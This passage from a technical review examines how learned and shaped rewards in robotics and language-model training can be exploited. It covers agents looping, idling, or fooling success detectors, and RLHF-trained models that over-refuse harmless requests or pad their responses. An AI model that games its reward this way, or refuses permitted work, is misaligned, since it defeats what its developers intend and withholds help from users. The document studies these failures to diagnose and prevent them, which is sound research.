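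*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that rewarding a robot for changes in progress encourages it to stay in a good state instead of risking an attempt to finish. Suppose the robot is at 90% progress, and a failed attempt would put it back at 0 for good. Success gains 0.1 and failure loses 0.9, so an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90%. If the reward is instead γΦ(s') − Φ(s) plus 1 for finishing, any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile.

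Tan and colleagues trained a vision-language model to estimate progress from several cameras and tested both forms of reward on three real-robot tasks. The average success rate was 85.0% with the discounted form and a bonus for finishing. Without this form of shaping, it was 41.3%, and the robots stopped in nearly finished states. This is direct evidence that agents exploit the shape of a visual reward. However, the simpler reward they describe also has no bonus for finishing, so the missing discount factor may not account for the whole drop.

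Their shaping also preserves only the goal as the model detects it, because the robot receives the reward for finishing when the model's progress estimate reaches 95%. In a separate test on 180 recorded attempts, the model classified the outcome correctly 92.8% of the time. A robot that finds a view the model misclassifies as success can earn the full reward, and potential-based shaping does not prevent this. Tan and colleagues therefore offer an optional check that gives an estimate less weight when predictions made from the starting image and from the goal image disagree.

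*ViStep-RL* (2026) compares agents rewarded for their level of progress with agents rewarded for the change in that level. Both groups act on images over many steps. The first group completed 22.6% of 500 test tasks, and the second completed 25.8%. On another 200 tasks, the figures were 12.0% and 15.5%. The gap is much smaller than in the robot experiment, but here both groups started from the same model and had the same training budget.

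Other designs discourage idling with extra terms. *Dejavu* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) rewards a robot when its next camera image resembles what came next in a similar past episode. A robot could earn this reward by standing still near a good view, so the method adds a bonus for movement, a bonus for progress and a penalty for idling. The progress bonus rewards gains but does not penalize losses, so it has the same weakness as the progress-only bonus in the bicycle example. A robot that moved back and forth could avoid the idling penalty and collect both bonuses, although a small penalty for each step would offset some of the gain.

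Even a reward function that penalizes lost progress can reward an agent for going in circles if different states look alike. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict how many steps apart two video frames are, and uses its prediction for consecutive frames as the reward. The paper describes a six-frame video in which a hand reaches towards a drawer, places an object inside and withdraws. We can label the frames A, B, C, D, B and G, where reaching in and withdrawing produce the same image, B. The first B is four steps from the end and the second is one step from it, so a network that sees single frames learns to predict the average, 2.5 steps, for both.

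If the network trained equally on all pairs of frames, the step from B to C would earn −0.5, C to D would earn 1 and D back to B would earn −0.5, so the loop would total 0, as it should. But Liu and colleagues sample nearby pairs more often to make the network more precise about single steps. If all pairs at a given distance are equally likely, B to C and D to B earn about −0.15 each, and the loop earns about 0.69. Wherever the same views can recur in this order, an agent could keep collecting reward by moving its hand in and out of the drawer.

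Liu and colleagues suggest giving the network several recent frames so that it can tell the two visits apart. The problem did not prevent learning on nine of their ten simulated manipulation tasks, where agents that were also rewarded for success completed the task almost every time.

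## Advantages used as rewards: preference learning and rewards read out of a policy

A learned reward can encourage an agent to repeat a useless loop, as with the hand that moved in and out of the drawer. This can also happen when the reward is learned from people's comparisons of short pieces of behaviour. Most methods assume that people prefer the piece containing more reward. If people instead prefer the piece with better decisions, these methods learn the optimal advantage but use it as the reward. Using the exact advantage this way would do no harm in the same environment, but using an estimate of it can stop an agent from ever finishing its task.

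### Two models of a person's choice

In a typical comparison, a person sees two segments, which are equally long stretches of behaviour, and picks the better one. The partial-return model assumes that the choice depends on the reward within each segment:

P(first preferred) = logistic(Σ r in first − Σ r in second)

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The regret model has the same form, but adds up optimal advantages A* instead of rewards. The regret of a step is the return the agent gives up by not taking the best action, which is minus the advantage.

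Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its goal. In one segment it takes two steps straight towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps straight away from it. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The second segment has a regret of 4, because the robot wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first segment 98% of the time.

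Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. Several of them had found in earlier work that the regret model fits real human preferences better than the partial return model. Whichever model is correct, the standard learning program fits a function of single steps whose totals predict people's choices. That function is the reward if people choose by partial return, but the optimal advantage if they choose by regret.

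### Why the exact advantage is a safe reward

Knox and colleagues prove that training on the exact advantage keeps the same policies optimal, whatever discount factor γ the new agent uses. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and no action has a positive one, so every state has an optimal value of 0 under the new reward. The action values are then

Q(s,a) = A*(s,a) + γ × 0 = A*(s,a)

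The actions with the highest Q are the best ones under the true reward. The discount factor behind the person's own judgements still matters, because A* depends on it.

The advantage is also easy to learn from, since each reward already includes an action's long-term consequences. In 100 random gridworlds, Knox and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values by trial and error. Agents learned faster from an advantage function estimated from 100,000 simulated preferences than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantage. But this training is unnecessary if the learned function really is the advantage, because the agent can take the action with the highest score in each state.

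### How estimation errors keep an agent from finishing

Comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine a constant added to every step's score, just as demonstrations of equal length can't.

We can see the effect on the cleaning robot's three-square strip, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting. Going forward has an advantage of 0 on both squares. Going back has an advantage of −2 on the middle square and −1 on the far square, where the robot bumps into the end and stays put. If we add 1.5 to each of these scores, going forward still scores highest on both squares, so a robot that picks the highest-scoring action drives to the charger. But bumping into the end earns 0.5 a step, so a robot trained with the scores as rewards can collect more and more by never reaching the charger.

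In any deterministic task without discounting, if some loop (a segment that starts and ends in the same state) has a positive total reward, the agent can repeat it forever and never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the agent has to finish to stop losing reward, even if the true reward favours carrying on. Tasks that should go on forever are especially sensitive to this because the best loop's total is 0 when there is no error, so a small negative error is enough to make finishing attractive.

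Knox and colleagues tested the rule by using each learned function both as a score for picking actions and as a reward for training. They did 1,080 runs, covering 90 gridworlds of at most ten squares, with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated preferences, segments of one or two steps, and choices with or without noise. The two uses performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better. In the other two, both uses performed close to optimally. The rule explains the failures well, but engineers can't yet use it to prevent them because nobody has worked out what determines the sign of the best loop in a learned function.

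A partial fix is to use absorbing states, as in imitation learning. Segments can then continue past the end of an episode, and each extra step counts as 0. An added constant affects a segment that ends early less than one that doesn't, so the comparisons contain information about the constant. In 30 gridworlds, this moved the highest score in each state closer to 0 and greatly improved agents trained on the scores. The highest scores still did not reach 0, so some bias towards or against finishing the episode can remain.

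Subtracting the highest score in each state from all the scores there would make the highest score exactly 0. This removed every difference between the two uses in the 90 gridworlds, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because people may have been judging partial returns after all. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example of how the subtraction can go wrong in that case. In a good state, staying has a reward slightly below 0 and moving to a bad state has a reward of 0. In the bad state, every action has a reward of -1. If the learned function is the true reward, an agent that trains on it stays in the good state. Subtracting the highest score in each state raises every reward in the bad state to 0, so the agent moves there. An agent that picks the action with the highest score makes the same mistake.

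### False beliefs stored as reward

Even a perfectly estimated advantage reflects the world as the person imagines it. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot that should reach a treasure on a grid as quickly as possible. The person comparing its movements believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, but the left edge is actually blocked.

A robot starts on the first of five squares in a row, with the treasure on the fifth and a reward of −1 per step. The person wrongly thinks the robot can reach the treasure in one step by going left. Under that belief, going left has an advantage of 0. Going right has an advantage of −2, because it leads to square 2, which the person believes is two steps from the treasure. An agent trained on these advantages can push at the left edge forever for a total of 0, or walk to the treasure for a total of −3. It pushes at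 the edge, just as the agent with the lookup table pushed at the moved wall in the corridor, but here the outdated information is the person's belief.

If a learner that uses the regret model wrongly assumes that the person knows the true layout, it also infers a reward for pushing at the edge, as happened with the demonstrator who didn't know that the wall had moved.

Marklund and Van Roy propose a third model of choice, the bootstrapped return. A segment's score is

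Σ r(s,a) + V(s_T)

where s_T is the segment's last state and V is the person's own estimate of the reward that will follow. The learner fits r and V together. The false belief about the left edge then raises V there and leaves r alone, so the engineer can keep r and discard V.

This works because r counts on every step while V counts only at the end. In a deterministic environment, moving a potential Φ from V into r, by subtracting Φ from V and adding Φ(s') − Φ(s) to each reward, changes a segment's score by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is its first state. Comparisons between segments with different first states can reveal this change. If both segments in every comparison start in the same state, the change cancels and r can contain any such shaping.

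In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner, but only one of them believed the grid wrapped around. They often disagreed when comparing short walks, but the learner recovered the same reward from both, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons. Learning was slower when V was larger relative to the reward. It was faster when they compared only walks that ended on the same square, because V then cancels.

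The simulated people chose exactly as the bootstrapped model assumes, which real people may not do. In a deterministic environment, the regret model's score is Σ r + V(s_T) − V(s₀), so it also depends on how promising the starting position was. The bootstrapped model can perfectly fit choices based on this score by setting r to the advantage and V to zero, which puts the false beliefs back into the reward. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that none of the three models recovers the right reward from a person who judges by advantage and has false beliefs. Whether their remedy works therefore depends on whether people judge a segment by how good its outcome is or by how much it improves on the starting position.

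### Rewards from diffusion policies

Engineers can also extract a reward from a policy trained to imitate an expert. Many robots now use diffusion policies, which start with a random action and remove the noise from it in small steps. To guide these steps, a network learns the score, the direction in which a small change would most increase the action's log-probability.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, show how the score relates to the expert's goal. For a maximum-entropy expert, log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/α, where α is the weight on the entropy bonus. V(s) doesn't depend on the action, so it disappears when we take the gradient with respect to the action:

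α × score = gradient of Q(s,a)

EnergyFlow uses a network that outputs a single number, the energy, for each state and action, and computes the score from the energy's gradient. Adding up these gradients along a path from one action to another gives the difference between their Q values. A network that output the score directly might not give a consistent ordering of actions, so it could rank action A above B, B above C and C above A.

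The energy ranks the actions within each state correctly, but it can't be used to compare states because each state can have its own unknown offset c(s). Ji and colleagues point out that such an offset generally doesn't have the form of potential shaping and can change the best policy.

Suppose an engineer recovers the correct advantages for the original training corridor, except that those for every action at L are 1 too high. Going left and then forward now earns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Going back from L earns 0.81 instead of −0.19, so an agent that moves between S and L forever earns about 3.8. This agent never enters the goal, even though the walls are unchanged and the actions at L are ranked correctly.

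EnergyFlow reduces this problem by subtracting a baseline from the reward. The baseline is the average reward for 16 random actions in the same state. Ji and colleagues used the result to train new agents on two simulated robot-arm tasks. Agents trained on the raw energy soon stopped improving. Subtracting the baseline made them nearly as successful as agents trained on a hand-designed reward, and they did best when they also received a reward for success.

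The baseline removes c(s), but it doesn't produce the advantage. The reward for the best action in a state is its margin over the average action, so the agent gets the most reward in states where random actions are disastrous. Suppose L also had a trapdoor action that ends the episode with no reward and has an advantage of −1. Subtracting the plain average of the actions in each state gives about 0.40 for going forward from L and 0.21 for going back. Finishing is then worth 0.44, and shuttling between S and L is worth 1.43. Subtracting the value of the best action would avoid this, but that action is hard to find when actions are continuous. The added reward for success may also have helped by giving the agent a reason to finish.

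### The reward inside a language model

A language model writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores.

In a conversation, each reply influences what the user writes next, but developers commonly train the model as if each reply were the whole task. This amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues note that this choice seems arbitrary if the scores are rewards. But if people choose by regret, the scores are advantages, and the reply with the highest score is best whatever the discount factor.

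As with the diffusion policy, comparing replies to the same prompt still leaves a separate reward offset undetermined for each prompt. These offsets are harmless when each reply is a separate task. But if a developer trained the assistant to maximise its total score over a conversation, the assistant could raise that score by steering the user towards messages with high offsets.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It builds on the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximise the reward r(x,y) for a response y to a prompt x, minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model π_ref. The penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model, which is usually the model before this training. The best policy is

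π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO therefore uses the log-ratio in the first term as the reward and adjusts the language model so that this reward predicts people's choices.

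Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and β is 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and the log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62. A prompt whose responses have rewards of 11 and 10 produces the same numbers. The log-ratios leave out β log Z(x), which is the value of the prompt, so each log-ratio is again an advantage, here in a problem that includes a bonus for staying close to the reference model.

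Comparisons of whole responses also don't determine how to divide the reward among the tokens. RLHF training commonly gives the full score at the end of the response and 0 before that, while the log-ratio gives each token its own share. For a given reward, these two schemes differ only by potential shaping over partial responses and a constant for each prompt, so they favour the same responses.

### How the log-ratio generalises

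A reward read from a model's own probabilities can fail in a way unrelated to shaping. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of reward model with an explicit one, using the same language model, data and training objective for both. The explicit version computes the reward by applying one extra linear layer to the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response.

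In their simplest test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four preferred responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed. Both reward models learned to rank these perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit model still ranked 100% of them correctly, while the log-ratio ranked only about 2% correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

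The log-ratio fails here because making one response more likely takes probability from others. If training makes the model more likely to begin with "Yes", some of that probability may come from "Sure", which could be used instead. Making "No" less likely can likewise make other ways of disagreeing more likely. Razin and colleagues analysed how one training step changes the reward of a response outside the training data. For the explicit model, with its internal representations held fixed, the change depends only on how similar the new response's representation is to those of the training responses, and these representations tend to reflect meaning. For the log-ratio, it also depends on whether the responses share tokens. In a simplified setting with one-token responses, they prove that the log-ratio's accuracy on new tokens stays at 50% however long training lasts.

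They repeated the comparison on ordinary chat data with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit model usually did better on paraphrased responses and on responses translated into French or Spanish. The log-ratio did as well or better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had found a more general weakness. On data like the training set, the explicit model was more accurate than the log-ratio in 52% of comparisons. On data from other sources it was more accurate in over 90%, although the log-ratio's accuracy was only about 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The explicit model also did better when the task changed from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news stories. The two studies therefore agree about changes of wording but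 not about changes of subject, where the result may depend on which subjects the researchers choose.

Small differences in accuracy can matter when a model keeps training on its own responses. Starting from the same model, Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the log-ratio.

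One proposed explanation was that the log-ratio is harder to learn, because the same model must both judge good responses and produce them. Razin and colleagues tested this with routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, which are much easier to check than to find. The log-ratio identified correct routes in 99.3% of test comparisons, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, yet the language model it was computed from produced no correct routes. This is possible because the reward depends on a ratio, so raising a correct route's probability from one in a billion to two in a billion gives the same reward as raising it from 10% to 20%.

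### Reconstructing what a language model was trained for

Calculating the log-ratio requires access to both models' probabilities. Other researchers have tried to reconstruct the reward from the text a trained model writes. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then learned a reward that scored non-toxic text above toxic text by a margin. This reward classified 84.2% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one.

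Retraining on the reconstructed reward worked about as well as training on the original. The table shows how often each model produced toxic continuations of a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Before RLHF | Original reward | Reconstructed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The larger model is a weak test, because even the original reward barely changed its behaviour. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because a program that learns from pairs of toxic and non-toxic text may become a good toxicity detector without revealing much about what this model was trained to do.

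Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reconstructed reward after each of 60 rounds of training and found eight versions that classified about equally well but used very different numbers. Some mainly punished toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. The researchers regard this variety as useful because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But the choice matters if the model can decide how much to write. One version gave toxic sentences an average reward of about 1, so a model that collected it for every sentence could gain by adding more toxic ones.

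*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the reward by comparing a model's responses before and after RLHF. A separate network receives one response from the trained model and several from the original model, all to the same prompt, and learns to pick out the trained model's response. With unlimited data, its score equals the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities plus an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Like DPO, the method therefore recovers an advantage but leaves the offset for each prompt undetermined. Unlike DPO, it stores the advantage in the separate network.

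To check the result, they trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on each of five known reward models and tried to recover each reward. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84–88% of response pairs. GPT-4 preferred new models trained on the recovered rewards to the originals in 45.8–49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. On average, the new models gained about 94% as much true reward as the originals.

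These new models started from the same language model and training settings as the originals, so the test resembles training on the advantage before the wall moves. DPO reproduced the original models slightly more closely, with a win rate of 49.6%. The recovered reward is therefore more useful for examining what a model learned than for reproducing it.

Beigi and colleagues split the recovered reward into contributions from many features and looked for those that were unusually strong in responses known to exploit a flawed reward. For a model that had learned to write too much, they found 22 such features, including repetition and needless caveats. For one that refused too often, they found 19, including stock refusals and hedging. Penalising these features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. The method needs roughly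 100 to 500 examples of a fault to find the features linked to it, so it is less useful for faults that nobody has noticed.

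## Retraining from scratch: rewards that no longer teach the behaviour they came from

Beigi and colleagues trained their new language models from the same starting point as the originals. A robot that starts with random movements is a harder test of a learned reward, because it passes through states that neither the expert nor a fully trained imitator visits. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found that rewards from modern imitation methods often fail this test, even in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

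### A reward that only has to correct the current agent

In adversarial training, most programs train the classifier only on the expert's steps and the agent's latest ones. The reward therefore only has to score the agent's current mistakes correctly.

Suppose an expert walks at a speed of 5 and the agent starts at 0. The classifier learns to score 5 above 0, and the agent speeds up. If the agent overshoots to 6, the classifier has to score 5 above 6. The data no longer contain any slow steps, so the classifier may learn that slower is always better. The agent slows to 5, matching the expert, and training stops. A new agent trained on the final reward starts at 0, where the reward is now highest, so it stays still.

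*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) points out that the classifier's output is arbitrary in regions that the agent has not explored and the demonstrations do not cover. When the researchers paused the agent after 2, 5 and 10 million steps and kept training the classifier, its output was unstable.

Older methods, such as the original maximum-entropy algorithm, fully train the agent on each candidate reward before changing it. GAIL and AIRL alternate between small updates to the reward and to the agent. In the walking example, the older procedure would correct a reward that favours standing still, because the fully trained agent would stand still and the next update would lower the reward for doing so. But this requires a complete run of reinforcement learning for every reward update.

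The f-IRL algorithm also runs maximum-entropy reinforcement learning on the current reward before each update. Ni and colleagues used its rewards, each learned from a single demonstration, to train new agents from scratch on four simulated robots. These agents reached 82–102% of the expert's return, compared with 79–96% for agents trained on rewards from maximum-entropy IRL. An agent trained on an AIRL reward scored −3% on Half-Cheetah, but AIRL's original agent had reached only 19% there, so this was not a case of a reward that produced good imitation and then failed in retraining.

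### New agents on old rewards

Sapora and colleagues gave their learners 100 demonstrations from an expert that had trained with PPO for 50 million steps. They used a version of GAIL with several published improvements, then trained new agents on the final learned reward and scored them with the true reward. On Ant, the new agents scored below zero. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, they improved for a while but stopped improving well short of a good policy.

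The classifier received only states as input, so the reward could not contain the action-dependent shaping that misled the agent in the corridor, but the failure still occurred. Training in small steps does not always cause this failure, since Zhang, Zhou and Zhou's AIRL rewards, learned with PPO, trained new agents well in five altered environments. The two studies differ in several ways, including the form of the classifier, so comparing them does not show which difference explains the results.

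Rewards learned from comparisons can fail in the same way. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) alternated between training an agent on Half-Cheetah and comparing pieces of its behaviour, using a total of 2,000 simulated comparisons. They varied the agent's total practice from 1 to 8 million steps. As the original agent practised more, it performed better, but new agents trained on the final reward performed worse. They think this happens because a well-practised agent supplies mostly good behaviour for comparison, so the reward model learns little about how to get from bad behaviour to good.

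In a second experiment, the agent had to stay in one of two rooms joined by a narrow gap. The original agents rarely went into the other room, and a single reward network sometimes gave a state there a higher reward than any state in the correct room. Some new agents trained on such a reward scored close to zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the rewards of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Averaging helps because the networks have different errors in unfamiliar states. If these errors are independent, the typical error of the average is about 45% (1/√5) of a single network's.

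### A buffer, an ensemble and fresh starts

Sapora and colleagues made three main changes to the training program to make its rewards reusable:

- The program keeps all the agent's past behaviour in a buffer and trains the classifier on it. In the walking example, the classifier would still have to score 5 above 0 after the agent had overshot to 6.
- Five classifiers learn from five separate agents, and the reward is the average of their outputs.
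- The program sometimes replaces an agent with an untrained one. The probability of this falls steadily during training, so the procedure starts close to the older methods and ends close to GAIL.

To see which changes mattered, they measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards in the states that the learning agents visited on Ant.

| Version | One agent | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
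| No changes | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Buffer only | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Fresh starts only | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Full method | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Full method without buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Full method without fresh starts | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Fresh starts made the largest difference because they force the classifier to keep scoring the states that untrained agents visit, which a new agent will visit too. A larger reward network lowered the correlation, so the original problem was not a lack of capacity. Correlation is an imperfect measure because harmless shaping can lower it, but the retraining results support the same conclusion. With enough training, new agents did much better on the improved rewards, although they still learned slowly on Walker and Ant.

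Methods that train language models to reason from expert examples use similar measures. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps buffers of good and bad answers from earlier rounds, updates the classifier several times for each update of the language model, and limits the size of the reward for any one token.

Another solution is to finish learning the reward before training any agent. NEAR learns its reward from recorded movements alone, then keeps it fixed. *FMP* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, notes that adversarial rewards for natural movement need retraining for every new policy, whereas a model trained in advance on the movement data can serve many tasks.

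### Evolving a potential for fast learning

A reward whose optimal policy is correct may still be slow to learn from. Ng and Russell asked in 2000, "Can we design IRL algorithms that recover 'easy' rewards?" The usual training objective does not favour such rewards, because it measures the difference between the expert's total reward and the agent's, and potential shaping changes both totals by the same amount.

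Sapora and colleagues therefore learn the shaping separately, after they have learned the reward. A neural network with parameters θ represents the potential, and a method called evolution strategies adjusts it. In each generation, the program makes 64 copies of the network and adds different random noise ε to the parameters of each. It trains a new agent from scratch with each copy's shaping and adds up the agent's performance over the whole run, so an agent that learns early scores higher than one that reaches the same level late. The parameters then change by

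α/(Nσ) × Σ score × ε

where N is the number of copies, σ is the size of the noise and α is the learning rate. This moves θ towards the noise that produced fast learners. The score uses the learned reward, because the true one is unknown.

Over 300 generations, this comes to 19,200 training runs, though a list of settings in the paper gives 600 generations. To save time, the researchers evolved the shaping on only the first part of training (20% for Hopper and Walker). So many runs make sense only if an engineer has a cheap simulator and wants to reduce practice somewhere expensive, such as on a real robot.

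New agents learned faster with the evolved shaping on all four robots. On Hopper and Humanoid they matched or exceeded the expert, and on Ant they scored thousands of points more than agents trained on the unimproved reward.

The researchers then retrained agents in two kinds of changed environment. In one, a random action replaced the agent's choice 5% of the time. In the other, ten variants of each robot had different limb sizes and joint ranges. The size of a leg segment on the ant robot, for example, could range from 0.05 to 0.11. In both tests, agents with the evolved shaping did better than agents trained on the same reward without it. They also outperformed behavioural cloning, whose performance fell sharply when the limbs changed.

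Sapora and colleagues shape the reward with Φ(s') − Φ(s), without a discount factor, and choose the last step's bonus so that the bonuses sum to zero over an episode. This guarantees the same best policy only if the agent doesn't discount future rewards, and PPO normally does. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a changed incentive, not only from better guidance.

### Why the expert's value function was unreliable

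In theory, the best potential is the optimal value function, which turns the reward into the advantage. Sapora and colleagues tested this with the value network from the expert's training. This shaping helped on Ant but slowed learning on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid.

Sapora and colleagues think this happens because the value network is accurate only in states the expert visits. An expert that runs smoothly generates little data about recovering from a stumble, so the network's values for such states may be poor. A beginner spends most of its time in these states and most needs guidance there. The evolved potential does not have to be accurate anywhere, as long as it helps agents learn quickly from the start. They suspect the value network worked on Ant because the beginner's states in that task were closer to the expert's, but they did not test this separately.

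An engineer who wants to train only in the original environment can get a shaped reward more easily. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities as the shaped reward and estimates it from the demonstrations before adversarial training begins, which gives the training a head start. If the dynamics changed, though, training on this reward would only reproduce the expert's old behaviour.

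### The best policy and the policy that training finds

The potential-shaping theorem doesn't determine which policy an agent finds in limited training. When a new agent fails, either the reward favours the wrong policy or the agent hasn't found the policy that the reward favours.

An engineer can often tell a faulty reward from a failed search for a policy by comparing totals of the learned reward. The reaching robot that folded its arm and spun earned more learned reward than a successful agent, so its reward was at fault. If a failed agent earns less than the expert, the reward ranks the two correctly, and the problem is at least partly in the search. Sapora and colleagues suggest that their stalled agents may have been stuck in policies that no small change would improve, however long they trained.

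The length of training can matter even when a new agent succeeds. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that adds a learned correction to a flawed reward. New agents with different random starts generally did well on the corrected rewards, and longer training improved the result in a simulation of pandemic policy. The paper still recommends training a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair, because the correction may not remain valid beyond that point.

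### Exact shaping with a limited view

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much shaping affects learning when it cannot change which policy is best. They used their grids with one gap in a wall or a line of lava, and changed the map every episode. The agents had no memory and saw only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares around them. They earned 1 minus a small time penalty for reaching the goal, and each episode lasted at most 324 steps.

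The researchers compared unshaped training with training under two shaping potentials. Each potential was the negative of the agent's distance to the goal, divided by its starting distance. One measured distance in a straight line, and the other used the shortest route around obstacles. They trained ten agents per condition with PPO for 3 million steps each, and chose their main comparisons in advance. The shaping guarantee also holds for agents with a limited view, except in episodes that run out of time, where the total bonus can differ by about 4% of the largest potential.

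The table shows the success rate averaged over all of training and, in brackets, how many of the ten agents never learned the task.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-route potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |

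The shortest-route potential helped in the lava task with both views, although the evidence for an improvement over no shaping was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499). Unshaped agents there soon learned to avoid the lava and then failed mostly by running out of time. Among five examined more closely, 88% of the episodes that ran out of time ended before the agent had crossed the line of lava. The shortest-route potential leads the agent through the gap, whereas the straight-line potential can lead it up to the lava beside the gap.

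In the wall task, agents did well without shaping. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential clearly slowed agents down (p = 0.002). Three agents never learned with the shortest-route potential and went round in loops until time ran out in almost every episode. The average difference with this potential could be due to chance (p = 0.22), but the three failures show that exact shaping doesn't guarantee that an agent learns an easy task.

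One possible cause is a small bonus for doing nothing. The potential at the start is −1 and γ is 0.99, so an agent that stays there receives 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01 per step. Over 324 steps this adds up to 3.24, more than an agent receives by going to the goal. The discounted total is only 0.96, while the discounted bonuses on the way to the goal total 1, so going to the goal is still best with discounting. But the training program rescales rewards as it runs, and the three looping agents collected more undiscounted reward in failed episodes than in successful ones.

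Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end of an episode, so that standing still no longer earned a bonus. Two of ten new agents still never learned, and the others looped about as often as before, so the bonus cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that an agent with a small view may be unable to estimate future rewards that depend on its position on the whole map, or that the reward rescaling may interfere, but they did not test either idea. Bahrpeyma also lists reward rescaling among the features of current training programs that can affect shaping's guarantees.

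The shift also made the signal the agent needed to discover the goal much weaker. The shortest route from the start is 12 squares, so the potential just before the goal became 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92, and the agent lost this amount on its last step. A quick success earns about 0.94, so reaching the goal produced almost no immediate reward. The best policy did not change, because the discounted bonuses along the way exactly offset this loss.

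### Fitting the potential to the agent's first estimates

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why adding a constant to a potential can matter so much. They study Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of each action's value and usually takes the action with the highest one. Suppose every estimate starts at Q₀ and an ordinary step has a task reward of r. The first time the agent tries an action, its estimate rises if

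r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀

and falls if the left side is smaller. For shaping to guide the agent well from the start, steps towards higher potential should pass this test and other steps should fail it.

Suppose the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 along a route of 48 steps, γ is 0.95 and r is 0. The first correct step earns a bonus of 0.95/48, or about 0.02. If Q₀ is 1, the threshold is 0.05, so even the correct step lowers the estimate and the agent tries something else next time. If Q₀ is −1, the threshold is −0.05, and a step back to the start, which earns −0.02, raises the estimate. The agent may then repeat whichever action it tried first.

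Müller and Kudenko correct this by adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state that does not end an episode. This adds b to the reward for each ordinary step. Choosing

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

cancels the effect of both the first estimates and the constant task reward. In the example with Q₀ = 1, b is 0.05, so the correct step now earns 0.07 and passes the test, while a step back earns 0.03 and fails.

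They tested the rule on a grid with a goal in the far corner and initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal gave a reward, agents found the best route within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the initial estimates. The optimal value function had the same weakness when used as a potential. On a 25 × 25 grid, agents that used it learned quickly when their estimates started at or very near 0, but did not learn within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

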